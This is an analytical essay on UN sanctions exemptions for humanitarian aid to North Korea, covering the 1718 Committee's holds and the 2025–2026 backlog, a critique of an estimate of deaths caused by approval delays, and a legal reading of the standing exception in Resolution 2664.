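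But the timing doesn't fully fit this account either. If the United States had stopped placing holds at New Year, the backlog should have cleared in the first weeks of 2019. Instead Triangle waited from February to August for most of what it wanted. Deutsche Welthungerhilfe, a German charity, received an approval that summer for only one of its seven original requests, as NK News clarified in a correction. Burton connects the faster approvals of July and August with reports of a severe drought, a poor harvest and rising cases of tuberculosis and malaria, and with aid groups' complaints about how the Committee was enforcing the rules. So the policy seems more likely to have loosened gradually through 2019 than all at once at New Year.

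Later events strengthen the case against the notice. Under the current version, which dates from June 2023, members approved every request through the end of 2024, but then left 17 projects waiting from the first half of 2025 until February 2026. The guidance was the same in both periods, so it cannot explain the difference. Clear guidance probably helps an application move quickly if no member wants to stop it, but does little otherwise.

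### Approvals from 2020 to 2024

Pascale Baeriswyl, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the Committee in 2023 and 2024, told the Council on 13 December 2024 that the Committee had approved 48 requests for humanitarian exemptions in those two years (UN Security Council, *Briefings by Chairs of subsidiary bodies of the Security Council*, 2024). She said it had approved every request submitted in her term, under "fast-track procedures" that her predecessors had set up.

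That is about 24 a year, well below the 38 of 2019. It is also hard to reconcile with the Committee's running total of 101 by 1 April 2024. Subtracting the 53 from 2018 and 2019 leaves 48 for the four and a quarter years from January 2020. If Baeriswyl counted the same way, the Committee must have approved as many requests in the last nine months of 2024 as in 2020, 2021 and 2022 combined. This could be true, because North Korea sealed its borders during the pandemic and few groups had a reason to apply. But it seems more likely that her figure includes extensions, of which IGNIS alone received two in her term.

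Either way, the lower numbers are not evidence of holds. Baeriswyl blamed North Korea's own pandemic restrictions for obstructing aid deliveries. An aid group that cannot get its goods over the border has little reason to ask for permission to send them, and one that already has permission asks for more time, as IGNIS did.

### The backlog of 2025 and 2026

The fast track stopped working in 2025. Seventeen projects pending since the first half of that year, more than the Committee approved in all of 2018, were still waiting in January 2026. Even a request submitted on 30 June 2025 would have waited 220 days when the Committee approved it on 5 February 2026. That is past the normal six-month limit on a hold, and any request submitted before early May had waited more than nine months. Either members used the extension for extraordinary circumstances, or nobody enforced the limits.

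Five of the projects involved South Korean nonprofits and the province of Gyeonggi, and four came from similar groups based in the United States and elsewhere. That leaves eight from international bodies, including the World Health Organization, UNICEF and the Food and Agriculture Organization. Most of the work concerned health care, water and sanitation, or nutrition for vulnerable people. The UN agencies had direct access to the Committee's Secretary, but their projects were still put on hold.

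Korea JoongAng Daily attributed the wait largely to American opposition. The Committee's lack of a chair at the start of February 2026 cannot explain delays that began in the first half of 2025. KBS World's *UNSC to Exempt Sanctions on Humanitarian Aid to N. Korea* also reports that Washington changed its position. Much of this coverage relies on unnamed diplomats and officials, some of them perhaps the same people, so it is weaker confirmation than the number of articles suggests. Russia's Foreign Ministry lent the account some support in June 2026, when it welcomed that the United States had stopped blocking consideration of aid projects for North Korea, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД приветствовал снятие блока США на ряд проектов по гумсодействию КНДР* (2026). Russia often criticises American sanctions policy, but it sits on the Committee and sees who places the holds.

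The events of February suggest the same. On Tuesday 3 February, South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Hyun, met the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, in Washington. Cho asked for American support on the pending exemptions, according to sources cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Blue House awaits North Korea's response after UN exempts sanctions* (2026). On Thursday the Committee approved all 17. Kim, reporting for Reuters, cited a South Korean newspaper's claim that President Trump had personally approved US support for the exemptions. If the claim is right, a procedure the Committee designed around written notes and a five-day deadline had come to depend on a head of state's agreement.

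The IGNIS approval of 18 September 2026 ended another gap in approvals, which lasted four months according to Reddy. More evidence is needed to show that this gap was a second backlog. A hold would cause such a gap, but so would a lack of applications, and North Korea's refusal of international aid programmes gives charities a good reason not to apply. An approval can also go unnoticed for a while if the applicant asks the Committee not to publish its details.

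### The case for allowing holds

Holds probably make refusals less common, because they keep a request pending while somebody finds out more. Five working days is a short time to send a list of 109 items to a capital, have specialists look at the X-ray system and the autoclave, and get instructions back. Without the power to hold, a diplomat who still had doubts on the fifth day would have to object, and the applicant might have to start again.

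The goods themselves can justify some caution. A tractor can pull an army trailer as well as a seed drill, and once it is in North Korea the government has much control over where it goes. Aid groups usually send their own staff to check, but they could not do so while the borders were closed, and in December 2024 Baeriswyl was still calling for North Korea to let international personnel in. The Committee had by then also lost its Panel of Experts, and she warned that members would have to analyse reports of violations themselves. Committee members have more reason to be careful before approving a request when diversion is harder to detect after delivery.

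This defence fits some holds better than others. In 2019 the Committee seems to have judged the items in Triangle's application separately, since it approved some goods for elderly people but held the items for food production. The 17 projects of 2025 seem different. They came from UN agencies and small charities and covered several kinds of work. If members had separate doubts about the risk of diversion in each project, it would be strange for all those doubts to end on the same Thursday, two days after a meeting of foreign ministers.

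It is also hard to see how an unexplained hold reduces diversion. If the United States feared in 2018 that plumbing parts for health facilities would end up in barracks, it could have asked for photographs of the finished work or a schedule of visits, and the applicant could have agreed or refused. A duty to give reasons would make that exchange possible. The best objection is that the reason may come from secret intelligence, which the United States would probably not want to share with a committee that includes China and Russia. But a government could give a general reason, such as concern about a particular recipient or item, without revealing its source.

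Haley also argued that a government that gives away sanctions relief has less to offer in negotiations. Supporters can add that the Council might never have agreed to ban all machinery and metals without giving its members a say over each exception. Haley's argument is hard to reconcile with the Council's stated intention, in paragraph 25, not to harm civilians, because using a water project as leverage relies on that harm. But the paragraph does not require the Committee to grant exemptions, so a member that withholds consent for political reasons does not violate it.

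The recent record gives little sign that the leverage works. Exemptions are useful in bargaining only if North Korea wants the aid, and it had been turning international aid programmes away. South Korea wanted the exemptions far more, and its foreign minister went to Washington to ask for them. One South Korean official said that aid should continue "irrespective of political circumstances", while another described the coming decision as a "good faith gesture" that could help restart contact with the North. Kim Jong Un had not responded to the overtures from Washington and Seoul when the Committee approved the projects.

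## Estimating what the delays cost

The holds of 2018 kept pumps, pipes and medical equipment out of North Korea for months. In August 2019, 38 North, a website that carries analysis of North Korea, published *The Human Costs of UN Sanctions and Funding Shortfalls for Humanitarian Aid* by Kee Park (an American physician who has worked on health projects in the country), Miles Kim and Jessup Jong. The paper estimated that about 4,000 people died in 2018 because aid fell short. It attributed only about one in seven of those deaths to waiting for exemptions, and the rest to a lack of money.

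### How the estimate works

Park's team compared two UN planning documents. One gave the number of people each aid programme meant to reach in 2018, and the other, from 2019, gave the number it had reached. For the people each programme missed, the team used published death rates with and without the aid to estimate how many would otherwise have lived. Féron, Eriksson Fortier and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Costs and Gendered Impact of Sanctions on North Korea*, reused the estimate two months later and broke it down by programme:

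| Programme | People targeted | People missed | Estimated deaths | Deaths attributed to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of severe acute malnutrition (under-fives) | 60,000 | 5,000 | 1,650 | 223 |
| Vitamin A supplements (under-fives) | 1,600,000 | 83,565 | 343 | 46 |
| Water, sanitation and hygiene | 356,891 | 91,891 | 703 | 95 |
| Emergency reproductive health kits | 341,500 | 337,750 | 1,272 | 172 |
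| Total | 2,358,391 | 518,206 | 3,968 | 535 |

The 1,272 deaths in the fourth row are those of 72 mothers and 1,200 infants. The kits hold supplies for life-threatening complications of childbirth, such as severe bleeding. The entries in the last column add up to 536, presumably because of rounding. Park's team wrote that the water programmes failed to reach 265,000 people, but the table implies that they did reach that many.

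Two-fifths of the estimated deaths, 1,650, are among 5,000 malnourished children who missed treatment. The estimate assumes that treatment would have saved a third of them, so a small change in that share or in the number of children who missed treatment would change the total a lot. In Global Health NOW's *How Sanctions Hurt North Korea's Children* (2019), Park and another colleague estimated that up to 2,772 children had died for lack of malnutrition treatment and vitamin A. Seventeen days later, the team put deaths from the same two causes at 1,993.

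The estimate for the kits depends more on untested assumptions. Based on an analysis that pooled several studies, the team assumed that a kit would have cut a mother's risk of death by 32.2% and a newborn's by 35.5%. But Féron and colleagues, Park among them, also describe North Korea's care during pregnancy and delivery as excellent. If hospitals could already treat many of these complications, the kits would have saved fewer lives. The 1,200 infant deaths also imply that about 10 in every 1,000 newborns die. *The Effect of Sanctions on the DPRK*, by Ryder, Ham and Park, gives a rate of 7.7 for 2019, which would reduce the 1,200 to about 920.

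In the 38 North article, Park's team said they wanted to change how people think about sanctions "rather than provide a definitive and accurate death count". But they called their total of 3,968 a minimum, because it leaves out private charities and, for three of the four programmes, everyone over five. These omissions make the total a minimum only if the numbers that went into it aren't too high. The vitamin A figure is an upper limit, since the team wrote that "up to" 343 children could have died.

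### How many deaths came from waiting

To separate delay from lack of money, the team assumed that every programme ran at half capacity while it waited for approval, and that each waited 99 days, the average for 2018. The article doesn't show the sum, but it is easy to reproduce:

½ × 99 ÷ 365 = 13.6%

13.6% × 3,968 ≈ 538

That matches the published 535, allowing for rounding. The team attributed the other 87% to funding shortfalls. UN agencies had asked for $111 million for 2018 and received $27.2 million, so lack of money was plainly a serious problem. But the 87% is only the remainder from the first calculation, and nobody measured it separately.

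The team gave no evidence that programmes ran at half capacity. The table below shows how the number of deaths changes under other assumptions. The 15-day wait is the reported average for 2019, and the 165-day wait is Concern Worldwide's, the longest that Ryder and colleagues give for 2018.

| Average wait | Programmes run at 75% | Programmes run at 50% | Programmes stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 41 | 82 | 163 |
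| 99 days | 269 | 538 | 1,076 |
| 165 days | 448 | 897 | 1,794 |

The half-capacity assumption also fits badly with the team's own data. A programme that runs at half capacity for 99 days and never catches up misses 13.6% of the people it meant to reach. For acute malnutrition that would be about 8,100 children, but UNICEF missed only 5,000, some of them for lack of money. For vitamin A it would be about 217,000 children, but only 83,565 were missed. Either these programmes kept running at well above half capacity or they caught up later, and in both cases delay killed fewer children than the table suggests. For water, the table may understate deaths from delay. In that programme, 13.6% of the target is about 48,000 people, more than half of those missed, which would attribute about 370 deaths to delay instead of 95.

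So 535 is a rough illustration, and the true number could be several times higher or lower. It still reflects the team's findings about delay much better than 3,968, which some accounts blame on sanctions as a whole. An article in The American Conservative attributed the larger figure to people being unable to get aid "due to sanctions", though the same sentence quotes the reference to funding shortfalls. Féron and colleagues encouraged this reading. They gave both causes next to the number, but their summary describes aid as "fatally obstructed by delays, red tape, and overcompliance with financial sanctions" and leaves out funding. *First Comprehensive Assessment of the Impact of Sanctions Against North Korea*, Women Cross DMZ's press release for the report, gives both causes but not the share due to each. The Korea Peace Now campaign commissioned the report to support its case for a peace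 agreement. Park helped write both the report and the original article, so the report does not independently confirm the figure.

Sanctions may also have caused some of the shortage of money by making donors nervous. Ryder and colleagues compared 2011 to 2014, when governments added fewer than 20 North Korean names a year to sanctions lists, with 2016 to 2018, when they added more than 80 a year. UN appeals fell short by an average of 57.3% in the first period and 72.6% in the second. North Korea was also testing nuclear weapons and missiles in the second period, which could have deterred donors even without sanctions. Even if sanctions caused the whole increase, it makes up only about a fifth of the later shortfall. A faster exemption procedure would recover little of that money, because donors who want to avoid North Korea altogether would not start giving if the committee answered requests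 sooner.

### The 22 delayed programmes

The Panel of Experts took a more concrete approach. Its report of March 2019, which the United Nations published, includes a list of 22 examples of disrupted aid. The UN agencies in Pyongyang supplied the list in December 2018 and updated it at the end of January. Three entries give dates that show where the time went:

- **Water systems.** A UN agency asked the Committee on 31 August 2018 for supplies for four gravity-fed systems. The Committee took 140 days to approve them. The systems were to serve 61,284 people, including about 4,300 children under five.
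- **Refrigerators.** Another request of 31 August took 49 days. By then the price of each refrigerator had risen from $2,400 to $2,994, so a budget for 20 bought only 16. The agency had started the purchase in May, with grants that would expire in December.
- **Wheelchairs, crutches and hearing aids.** A charity applied to its government on 12 October 2018. The government took 83 days to pass the request on, and the Committee approved it 27 days later. The people who needed the equipment had been waiting for more than ten months.

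Delays also occurred outside the Committee. By the end of January 2019, the Committee had approved ten of the requests on the list and was considering one. Six were still with governments, including a charity's request, submitted the previous May, for drilling-rig parts to complete 35 wells. UN agencies had not yet submitted another four. The remaining entry describes the water sector as a whole.

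This list gives only limited support to the mortality estimate. Half of the 535 deaths attributed to delay come from delays in acute malnutrition treatment and vitamin A, but the list has no entries for either. This is unsurprising, since food and medicine need no exemption. The list includes reproductive health kits, but the agency had not yet sent its request to the Committee, so the Committee's average response time does little to explain why the kits were late. Water, with 95 of the 535 deaths, is the only one of the four programmes for which the list records a long wait at the Committee.

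The agencies could say which part a project was missing and since when, but they were less able to say what happened to the people who went without. Most of the harm on the list is a forecast. For example, 150,000 pregnant women "will not have access to safe delivery", and children are "at risk" of diarrhoea. Ryder and colleagues later repeated the forecast about pregnant women as something that had happened. The agencies also wanted quicker approvals, which gave them a reason to describe the worst case. To know how many people fell ill because of the delays, somebody would have had to compare villages that received a water system on time with similar villages that didn't. The Panel recommended that the UN assess the humanitarian impact of sanctions, but Ryder and colleagues report that it has not formally done so.

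### Costs that waiting times miss

An average approval time covers only the period between the Committee receiving a request and answering it, so it leaves out much of the delay the procedure causes. UN agencies told the Panel in 2018 that they could submit requests only once every six months. If a need arose just after one submission, an agency could therefore have to wait almost six months before requesting approval.

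Charities also spend time on applications they don't legally need. According to Ryder and colleagues, most organisations ask permission for everything they send. One organisation told the Panel that needing legal expertise to understand the sanctions had at times harmed its other work.

Some suppliers stay away because they must quote for orders that may never go ahead, and some would rather not trade with North Korea at all. Ryder and colleagues found that as suppliers withdrew, the remaining ones faced less competition, so prices rose and quality fell. One charity told the Panel that its donations fell by 72.9% from 2018 to 2019 and by a further 27.7% in 2020, to about a fifth of their 2018 level. Banks' reluctance to handle payments makes these problems worse.

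The pandemic made even quick approvals less useful. Some exemptions expired while North Korea's borders were closed, and holders who still wanted to go ahead had to apply again. The Committee's statistics include both the expired exemption and any replacement as approvals, although the expired one delivered nothing.

The figures leave out organisations that left or never applied, but blaming the exemption procedure for all of these absences would overstate its effect. Save the Children left in 2017, saying that sanctions had made its work too difficult, but the Council did not adopt the ban on all machinery and metals until that December. Féron and colleagues make a similar mistake when they blame that ban for delaying the opening of IGNIS's rehabilitation centre in Pyongyang "since 2016", more than a year before the ban existed.

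North Korea's own health ministry may suffer the largest uncounted harm, because it has no way to apply for an exemption. According to Ryder and colleagues, to replace a broken circuit board in an X-ray machine, the ministry would have to find a willing vendor, obtain foreign currency, get a payment through without a bank, and clear Chinese customs. UN agencies and charities can ask the Committee for help with the sanctions, but they run only a small part of the health system.

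### How much was the government's own doing?

Many people would say that the North Korean government caused most of the harm itself. It spends heavily on its armed forces and strictly controls aid workers' movements. It turned down an offer of COVID-19 vaccines and kept relief goods waiting at its closed border. The country's health problems also long predate the sectoral measures. 38 North's *Maternal and Child Health in North Korea* (2026) describes long-standing constraints from economic disruption, ageing infrastructure and chronic shortages of medical supplies. Tuberculosis alone killed about 20,000 people in 2018, five times the whole mortality estimate.

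National statistics don't show conditions clearly worsening when sanctions tightened. The share of children with stunted growth fell from 28% in 2015 to 17% in 2020, according to figures cited by Ryder and colleagues. The 2020 figure comes from the government's report to the UN, and stunting might have fallen further without sanctions. Still, anyone who claims that sanctions undid earlier progress in child health has to explain this fall. Ryder and colleagues say that the government and the sanctions share responsibility, but don't try to say how much belongs to each.

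The objection is probably right about the total harm, but it matters less for judging the exemption procedure, because that depends on how much harm a quicker answer would have prevented. A government that neglects its water pipes makes imported ones more valuable, so its neglect can increase the harm done by the Committee's delay. In 2018 the border was open and aid was getting through, and UNICEF treated 55,000 malnourished children that year. Whatever the government was spending on missiles, the four water systems could have supplied people months earlier if the Committee had answered in September.

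After the border closed, faster approval could have saved hardly anyone, because the goods could not get in. The same may be true of the 17 projects in the 2025 backlog. Park's method would estimate the deaths from that wait, but only by assuming that North Korea would have accepted the aid.

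## Deciding whether Resolution 2664 covers an activity

A UN agency that wanted to install four more water systems in North Korea today would still need the 1718 Committee's permission for steel pipes. But Resolution 2664 would let it pay a listed ministry to truck them inland without asking the committee. An aid group has to know what the exception covers before it plans a project, because an unnecessary application can waste months and failing to submit a required one can put the group in breach of sanctions.

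### The exceptions for Somalia, Afghanistan and Haiti

The Council first tried standing exceptions in single countries. In Resolution 1916 (2010), it allowed the UN, certain humanitarian organisations and their partners to make payments for urgent aid in Somalia, despite the asset freeze there. The exception covered only payments, and it expired after twelve months unless renewed, until the Council removed the time limit in 2020.

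Afghanistan needed a broader exception because, after the Taliban took power in August 2021, people on a UN sanctions list were running the government, and an aid group could hardly pay a tax or an electricity bill without giving them money. The United States proposed an exception that December. According to Security Council Report (2021), France, Estonia, India and the United Kingdom wanted a six-month limit, while the American draft allowed twelve months. China apparently found even twelve months unacceptable. About an hour after putting that version in final form, the United States replaced it with one that had no expiry date but required a review after a year. The Council adopted this version as Resolution 2615. It covers humanitarian assistance and "other activities that support basic human needs" in Afghanistan, and it has no list of approved providers.

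In October 2022 the Council used Resolution 2653 to create both an asset freeze for Haiti and an exception to it. The exception used the phrase about basic human needs from the Afghanistan exception, but applied only to a list of providers much like the one in the Somalia exception.

### Negotiating one exception for every regime

Ireland and the United States circulated a draft humanitarian exemption covering all UN asset freezes on 2 November 2022. The negotiations were difficult, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on Resolution Establishing a Standing Humanitarian Carve-out to UN Sanctions Regimes* (2022). The two governments proposed a third version that would stand unless a member objected by noon on 6 December, and China and Russia objected. The Council adopted a fourth version as Resolution 2664 on 9 December, with fourteen members in favour and India abstaining.

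A major dispute was whether the exception should cover the sanctions on ISIL (Islamic State in Iraq and the Levant) and Al-Qaida. China, France, India, Kenya and Russia worried that aid would reach terrorists, and they thought the risk was greater under this regime because it lists people and groups in many countries. Brazil, Mexico, Norway and the United Kingdom wanted the exception to be as broad as possible. Some of them argued that an exception that left out this regime would not work, because the regime has a long list and a wide reach. The compromise was to apply the exception to these sanctions for two years and then decide again. France and India had wanted one year.

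India's ambassador, Ruchira Kamboj, chaired the vote because India held the Council's presidency that month. She said that terrorist groups had exploited humanitarian carve-outs, "making a mockery of sanctions regimes", and that some listed groups in India's neighbourhood had turned themselves into charities to evade sanctions (UN Security Council, *General issues relating to sanctions*, 2022). India had asked for stricter reporting and a bigger role for the Monitoring Team, the experts who follow the ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions. These objections were about terrorism and have little bearing on North Korea.

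Russia voted for the resolution but called its coverage "fairly limited". Its representative, Anna Evstigneeva, said that exceptions should work smoothly and free of any individual state's politics. Russia had demanded something similar during the American holds of 2018. She mainly criticised the resolution for doing nothing about the sanctions that governments add to the UN's own. For example, she said that fear of these extra sanctions made suppliers, shippers and banks turn away aid business with North Korea that the Council allowed. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, gave a different explanation that day, in footage published by the UN (2022): "The impediment to humanitarian assistance there is the DPRK government itself".

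China also blamed unilateral sanctions, which it considered a greater legal and political risk to aid agencies than the Council's. It pointed out that it had proposed a standing exception for certain agencies in February 2022 and warned that the new one must not become an excuse for keeping old sanctions in place. The United Arab Emirates welcomed the resolution but said that "some genuine humanitarian organizations may be left out". It also saw some potential for over-compliance and asked for regular reviews. During the negotiations, China and Russia, by contrast, had argued for a more limited group of providers. They achieved little, though the final version dropped the "contractors" of humanitarian organisations.

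### Reading the resolution

Konstandakis's *UN Security Council, Resolution 2664 on Humanitarian Exemptions to UN Sanctions Regime* reproduces the resolution's text for students of the law of war. Paragraph 1 sets out the exception in a single sentence of about 200 words.

The exception in Resolution 2664 covers providing, processing or paying funds and other assets, and providing goods and services. "Processing" includes a bank passing on a charity's money. The original Somali exception was narrower and covered only payments. Each act must be necessary to deliver humanitarian aid on time or to support other work that meets people's basic needs.

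States must still freeze what listed parties own. If a minister is listed, a UN agency may pay his ministry for a service the agency needs for its aid work, but his savings stay frozen. Arguably, a state must also release frozen money when aid cannot go ahead otherwise, for example so that a listed port authority can buy fuel for the crane that unloads food. But paragraph 1 opens by preserving the duty to freeze, which makes such a release harder to defend than a payment to the port.

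**Covered providers.** The exception applies to aid by:

- the UN, including its funds, programmes and specialised agencies;
- other international organisations;
- humanitarian organisations with observer status at the General Assembly, and their members, which brings in the national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies;
- non-governmental organisations that have bilateral or multilateral funding and take part in a UN response plan, another UN appeal, or one of the "clusters" through which the UN's humanitarian office coordinates aid groups;
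- the employees, grantees, subsidiaries and implementing partners of all these, while they act in that role;
- "appropriate others" that a sanctions committee adds for its own regime.

The resolution's entry for non-governmental organisations refers to those that are "bilaterally or multilaterally funded". It doesn't define the phrase, which normally means funded by governments or international bodies. A charity funded entirely by private donations could therefore have trouble qualifying, even if it takes part in a UN appeal.

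**Reasonable efforts.** In paragraph 3 the Council asks providers to use "reasonable efforts to minimize" any prohibited benefit to listed parties, including by checking their partners and managing risk. Lewis and Modirzadeh (2022), in *The U.N. Security Council Adopts a Standing Humanitarian “Carve-Out”*, stress that the Council did not ask for "all possible efforts" or rule out such benefits altogether. In their view, it rejected the stricter approach that forbids any support to a listed party. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, says the text requires these efforts, but the verb in paragraph 3 is "requests", while the exception itself begins with "decides". It would be unwise for a provider that takes no precautions to rely on this distinction. However, a permitted delivery does not become a violation because one sack of rice is stolen.

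**Earlier exceptions.** Under paragraph 4 of Resolution 2664, the new exception replaced the earlier ones for Somalia and Haiti, and it overrides earlier resolutions where they conflict with it. The UN Security Council kept the Afghan exception, probably because replacing it would have excluded aid groups that are not on Resolution 2664's list of covered providers. The Council still encouraged states and aid providers to make full use of the Afghan exception in Resolution 2763 of December 2024. That exception covers only activities in Afghanistan, so a group helping Afghan refugees in Pakistan who must deal with a listed Taliban official there would have to rely on Resolution 2664.

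The exception also applies automatically to every asset freeze that the Council imposes or renews later, unless the Council explicitly decides otherwise. Lewis and Modirzadeh point out that narrowing it would need an affirmative decision, with nine votes and no veto. A single permanent member can therefore keep the exception in force even if the other 14 members want to narrow it, whereas in the committees a single member can hold up an exemption request. The protection is weaker for new sanctions, since a permanent member could threaten to veto a new asset freeze unless the Council agreed that the exception would not apply to it.

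The remaining paragraphs deal mostly with supervision. The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator, its most senior humanitarian official, briefs the committees every year on aid provided under the exception, including any diversion of it. The committees must publish guidance and monitor how the exception works. In paragraph 7, the Council asked the Secretary-General to report on the humanitarian harm done by its other sanctions and to recommend ways to reduce it, including further standing exceptions.

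### The two-year limit for ISIL and Al-Qaida

The Council removed the time limit on 6 December 2024, three days before the exception would have lapsed for this regime. The UN (2024) reported that the Council adopted Resolution 2761 unanimously. India, which had abstained in the earlier vote, was no longer a member.

Switzerland and the United States drafted the new resolution. Russia wanted only another two years and stronger wording on diversion, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution Extending the Application of Resolution 2664* (2024). It conceded on the term and got some of the wording it wanted. The final text refers to reported cases in which ISIL and Al-Qaida abused non-profit organisations, including as fronts for raising and moving money. It also suggests that providers should use reasonable efforts to eliminate prohibited benefits, whereas the Council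 had previously asked providers to minimise them. This is stricter, but the standard is still reasonable efforts, so it does not make a provider liable for every loss. A charity working near ISIL or Al-Qaida should still expect closer questions about diversion than one working only in Haiti.

### Four questions for an aid group

An aid group can check an activity against the resolution by asking four questions. A "no" to the first makes the others unnecessary.

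1. Is the obstacle an asset freeze? The group should find the exact paragraph that stands in its way. If that paragraph imposes a sectoral measure, the exception does not help. Lewis and Modirzadeh note that travel bans and arms embargoes are outside it too. In Guinea-Bissau, where the only UN sanction they found was a travel ban, the exception had nothing to apply to.
2. Is the provider on the list? A UN agency can answer at once. A charity should have a document to show its bank, such as a grant letter, a partnership agreement with a UN agency, or the response plan in which it appears.
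3. Is the act necessary for humanitarian assistance, or to support another activity that supports basic human needs? The word "necessary" seems to apply to both halves of this question. A fee at the only bridge into a flooded district passes easily. Rent to a listed landlord is harder to justify if there is a suitable building next door.
4. Has the Council decided otherwise for this regime? The group should read the resolution that imposed or last renewed the freeze. If it contains nothing on the subject, the exception applies. For work in Afghanistan, the group should look at Resolution 2615 first, because it does not depend on the list of providers.

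### Three cases from North Korea

Suppose a flood cuts off a county and the Ministry of the People's Armed Forces, which is on the UN list, has the only trucks that can get through. It charges a fee to carry medicines, and no UN measure prohibits the medicines themselves. The table compares a UN agency paying this fee, a charity paying it, and a UN agency importing steel pipes to repair the county's water supply.

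| | UN agency pays the ministry | Charity outside any UN appeal pays the ministry | UN agency ships steel pipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the obstacle an asset freeze? | Yes | Yes | No, it is the ban on metals |
| Is the provider on the list? | Yes | No | Makes no difference |
| Is the act necessary for aid or basic needs? | Yes | Yes, but this is not enough | Makes no difference |
| Has the Council decided otherwise for North Korea? | No | No | Makes no difference |
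| Does the 1718 Committee have to consent? | No | Yes | Yes |

Resolution 2664 permits the UN agency to pay the army to transport the medicines despite the asset freeze, and the UN 1718 Sanctions Committee confirms in Notice No. 7 that the agency needs no exemption from the freeze. The agency should still get the price in writing, pay only for the transport, and check that the medicines arrive. If a civilian company could deliver them just as quickly, the agency would struggle to show that paying the army was necessary. No member of the Committee can place a hold on the payment, but the agency's bank may refuse the transfer, or national law may restrict it.

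The charity's payment goes to the same ministry for the same purpose, but the charity is not on the list. It must ask the Committee to exempt the payment under paragraph 25 of Resolution 2397, and any of the 15 members can hold the request. The ministry gains the same amount from either fee, so the different treatment reflects the Council's trust in the provider. The Global Observatory's *Milestone in the Security Council* (2022) calls this a "white-list approach" and says it is meant to reduce the risk of abuse. That aim is reasonable, but the approach leaves a small, honest charity in the position the United Arab Emirates described.

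The charity may be able to get onto the list. If UNICEF hires it as an implementing partner to distribute the medicines, the exception covers the fee, but not the charity's separate project in the next county. The charity could also join a UN appeal, if there is one and it has the right kind of funding.

It is less clear whether Resolution 2664 covers the charity if it already takes part in a UN response plan for another country, such as Yemen. The old exceptions for Somalia and Haiti each referred to the plan for that country, but Resolution 2664 refers to UN response plans in general, so the charity could argue that its place in the Yemen plan qualifies it everywhere. But the list covers partners only while they are "acting in those capacities", and a cautious bank could apply the same limit to the charity itself. An organisation in this position would do better to ask the Committee before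 making a payment that relies on this argument.

The steel pipes fall under the ban on metals, so the agency's place on the list does not exempt them. The UN 1718 Sanctions Committee has stated in Notice No. 7 since June 2023 that such goods still need a case-by-case exemption. Resolution 2664 therefore did not end holds on them, and requests from UN agencies were among the 17 that waited until February 2026.

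The exception applies to all UN sanctions regimes, but within each one it covers only the asset freeze. Some early accounts made it sound broader. Global Observatory wrote the week after the vote that the exception replaced North Korea's system of exemptions by request, though it did so only for the asset freeze. Thomas-Greenfield had told the Council that members were voting on the carve-out aid groups wanted for "all United Nations sanctions regimes".

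If the listed ministry unloads the pipes for a fee, the agency can pay the fee under the exception but needs an exemption to import the pipes. The agency should therefore check the fee and the import separately.

### Could the exception cover the pipes after all?

Paragraph 1 could also be read more broadly, to mean that states must not obstruct the aid at all. The Council decided that the listed acts "are permitted" and that they "are not a violation of the asset freezes". Lawyers usually try to give every phrase some effect, and "are permitted" would be redundant if it meant only that the acts do not violate the asset freezes. The acts include providing goods, and paragraph 4 gives paragraph 1 priority over any earlier resolution that conflicts with it. On this reading, the exception would override the ban on metals, and the UN agency could ship its pipes.

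The rest of the resolution makes this reading unlikely. In paragraph 7 the Council asked whether it should create more standing exceptions to its other measures, which it would have had little reason to ask if it had just created them. Negotiators had also argued over whether the resolution should deal with other types of sanctions, and China and Russia got a report on them instead. The phrase "are permitted" can be read more narrowly, for example as an instruction to states not to use a law with another name to block a payment that the freeze no longer blocks.

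For North Korea, the Committee's 2023 notice leaves little room to argue that Resolution 2664 reaches beyond the asset freeze, and a customs officer would follow the notice. The Committee decides by consensus, so every Council member at the time, including Russia and China, accepted that activities restricted by other measures still require an exemption.

### What counts as a basic human need

The Council did not define "basic human needs" and noted only that they differ with the context. Lewis and Modirzadeh knew of no settled legal meaning. They suggest that a broad reading could include education and measures to protect people, as well as lifesaving aid. The Carnegie Endowment gives a shorter list of typical needs: food, water, healthcare and shelter.

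Human rights law is one guide to which activities the resolution covers. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises a right to a standard of living adequate for health and well-being, including food, clothing, housing and medical care. Sanitation and maternity care fit easily within that right. A lawyer could go further and include schooling, safe working conditions or legal help for people who lost their identity papers in a flood, since other parts of human rights law protect these.

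The wording somewhat supports a fairly wide reading. The Council permitted humanitarian assistance and "other" activities, so the second category must include something beyond emergency relief, such as keeping a town's water plant running for years. But the word "basic" must exclude something, and a reading based on every recognised human right would exclude very little. A clinic or a water system is covered on any reading, and a primary school probably is too. A job-training scheme is doubtful enough that an aid group should ask its government before paying a listed party to host it.

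### Banks, trucking companies and other contractors

Whether Resolution 2664 protects private companies depends largely on what the list of providers in paragraph 1 describes. The Council dropped "contractors" from that list, which might suggest that companies have no protection. But the list, which begins "by the United Nations", comes after both the payments and the aid, so it could apply to either. If it describes who makes the payments, a bank or trucking company falls outside the exception unless it counts as an implementing partner. If it describes who delivers the aid, anyone may make or process a payment that a listed provider's aid work needs.

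The broader reading fits the text better. UN agencies rely on banks to process their payments, so the word "processing" would achieve little if the resolution did not cover banks. Britain told the Council that the resolution would help humanitarian providers "and their service providers", and Norway expected it to give clarity to the private and financial companies that aid groups depend on. Both governments had sponsored the resolution, so they had an interest in presenting it as useful, but no member contradicted them at the meeting.

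On this reading, dropping "contractors" still has an effect. A trucking company that UNICEF hires can pay a toll to a listed armed group if UNICEF's delivery needs it. The same company could not claim the exception for its own aid project, because contractors are not among the providers the resolution names. It might also lose protection if it paid more than the delivery required, so a careful company would ask UNICEF to confirm in writing what the payment is for.

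### Adding providers to the list

A sanctions committee can close some of these gaps by adding "appropriate others" to the list for its own regime. The Council set no criteria or deadline for this and did not require any committee to add anyone. The 1718 Committee restates this power in a footnote to Notice No. 7 but does not name any provider it has added.

Being added by a committee would be much more useful to a charity than an exemption. An exemption normally lasts nine months and covers one set of activities. The resolution puts no time limit on an addition, so the charity could keep making covered payments without further requests. The resolution also doesn't seem to prevent a committee from adding a whole class, such as every organisation that has completed two exempted projects without a reported diversion. This would help small charities that have a good record but aren't part of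 a UN appeal.

But a committee would have to agree to the addition by consensus, so any one member could block it. A member might also be more cautious than usual, because it would give up the chance to examine the charity's later payments. Even if the committee agreed, the addition would cover only the asset freeze, and the charity would still have to ask about its pipes.

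## Putting the standing exception into practice

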